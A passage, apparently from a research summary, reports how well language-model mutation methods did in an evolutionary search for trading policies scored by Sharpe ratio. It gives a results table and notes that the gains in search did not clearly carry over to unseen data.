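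Siper and colleagues tested each method in 36 searches of 1,000 evaluations, across three markets. Fitness was the Sharpe ratio, which compares a policy's returns with how much they vary. The search score in the table is the area under the curve of the best fitness found so far on validation data, so dividing it by 1,000 gives roughly the average of that best fitness over the search.

| Mutation method | Search score | Mean fitness on later, unseen data |
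|---|---|---|
| Direct edits to the program tree | 569.9 | 0.35 |
| Language model, labelled examples only | 527.9 | 0.48 |
| Language model with preference training, writing code | 693.0 | 0.30 |
| Language model with preference training, writing plain language | 751.2 | 0.45 |

The full method scored 32 per cent higher than direct tree edits. Comparing the second and fourth rows, which showed a gain of 42 per cent, is closer to a test of step-size control because both use the same model and plain language. Writing plain language rather than code added 58 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 124, so that part of the gain is less certain.

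The improvement in search did not clearly carry over to new data. The model trained only on labelled examples had the highest mean fitness on new data, although it had the lowest search score of the four and controlled the size of its mutations much less well. Siper and colleagues treat the differences between representations on unseen data as descriptive and base their claim for language on the search scores.
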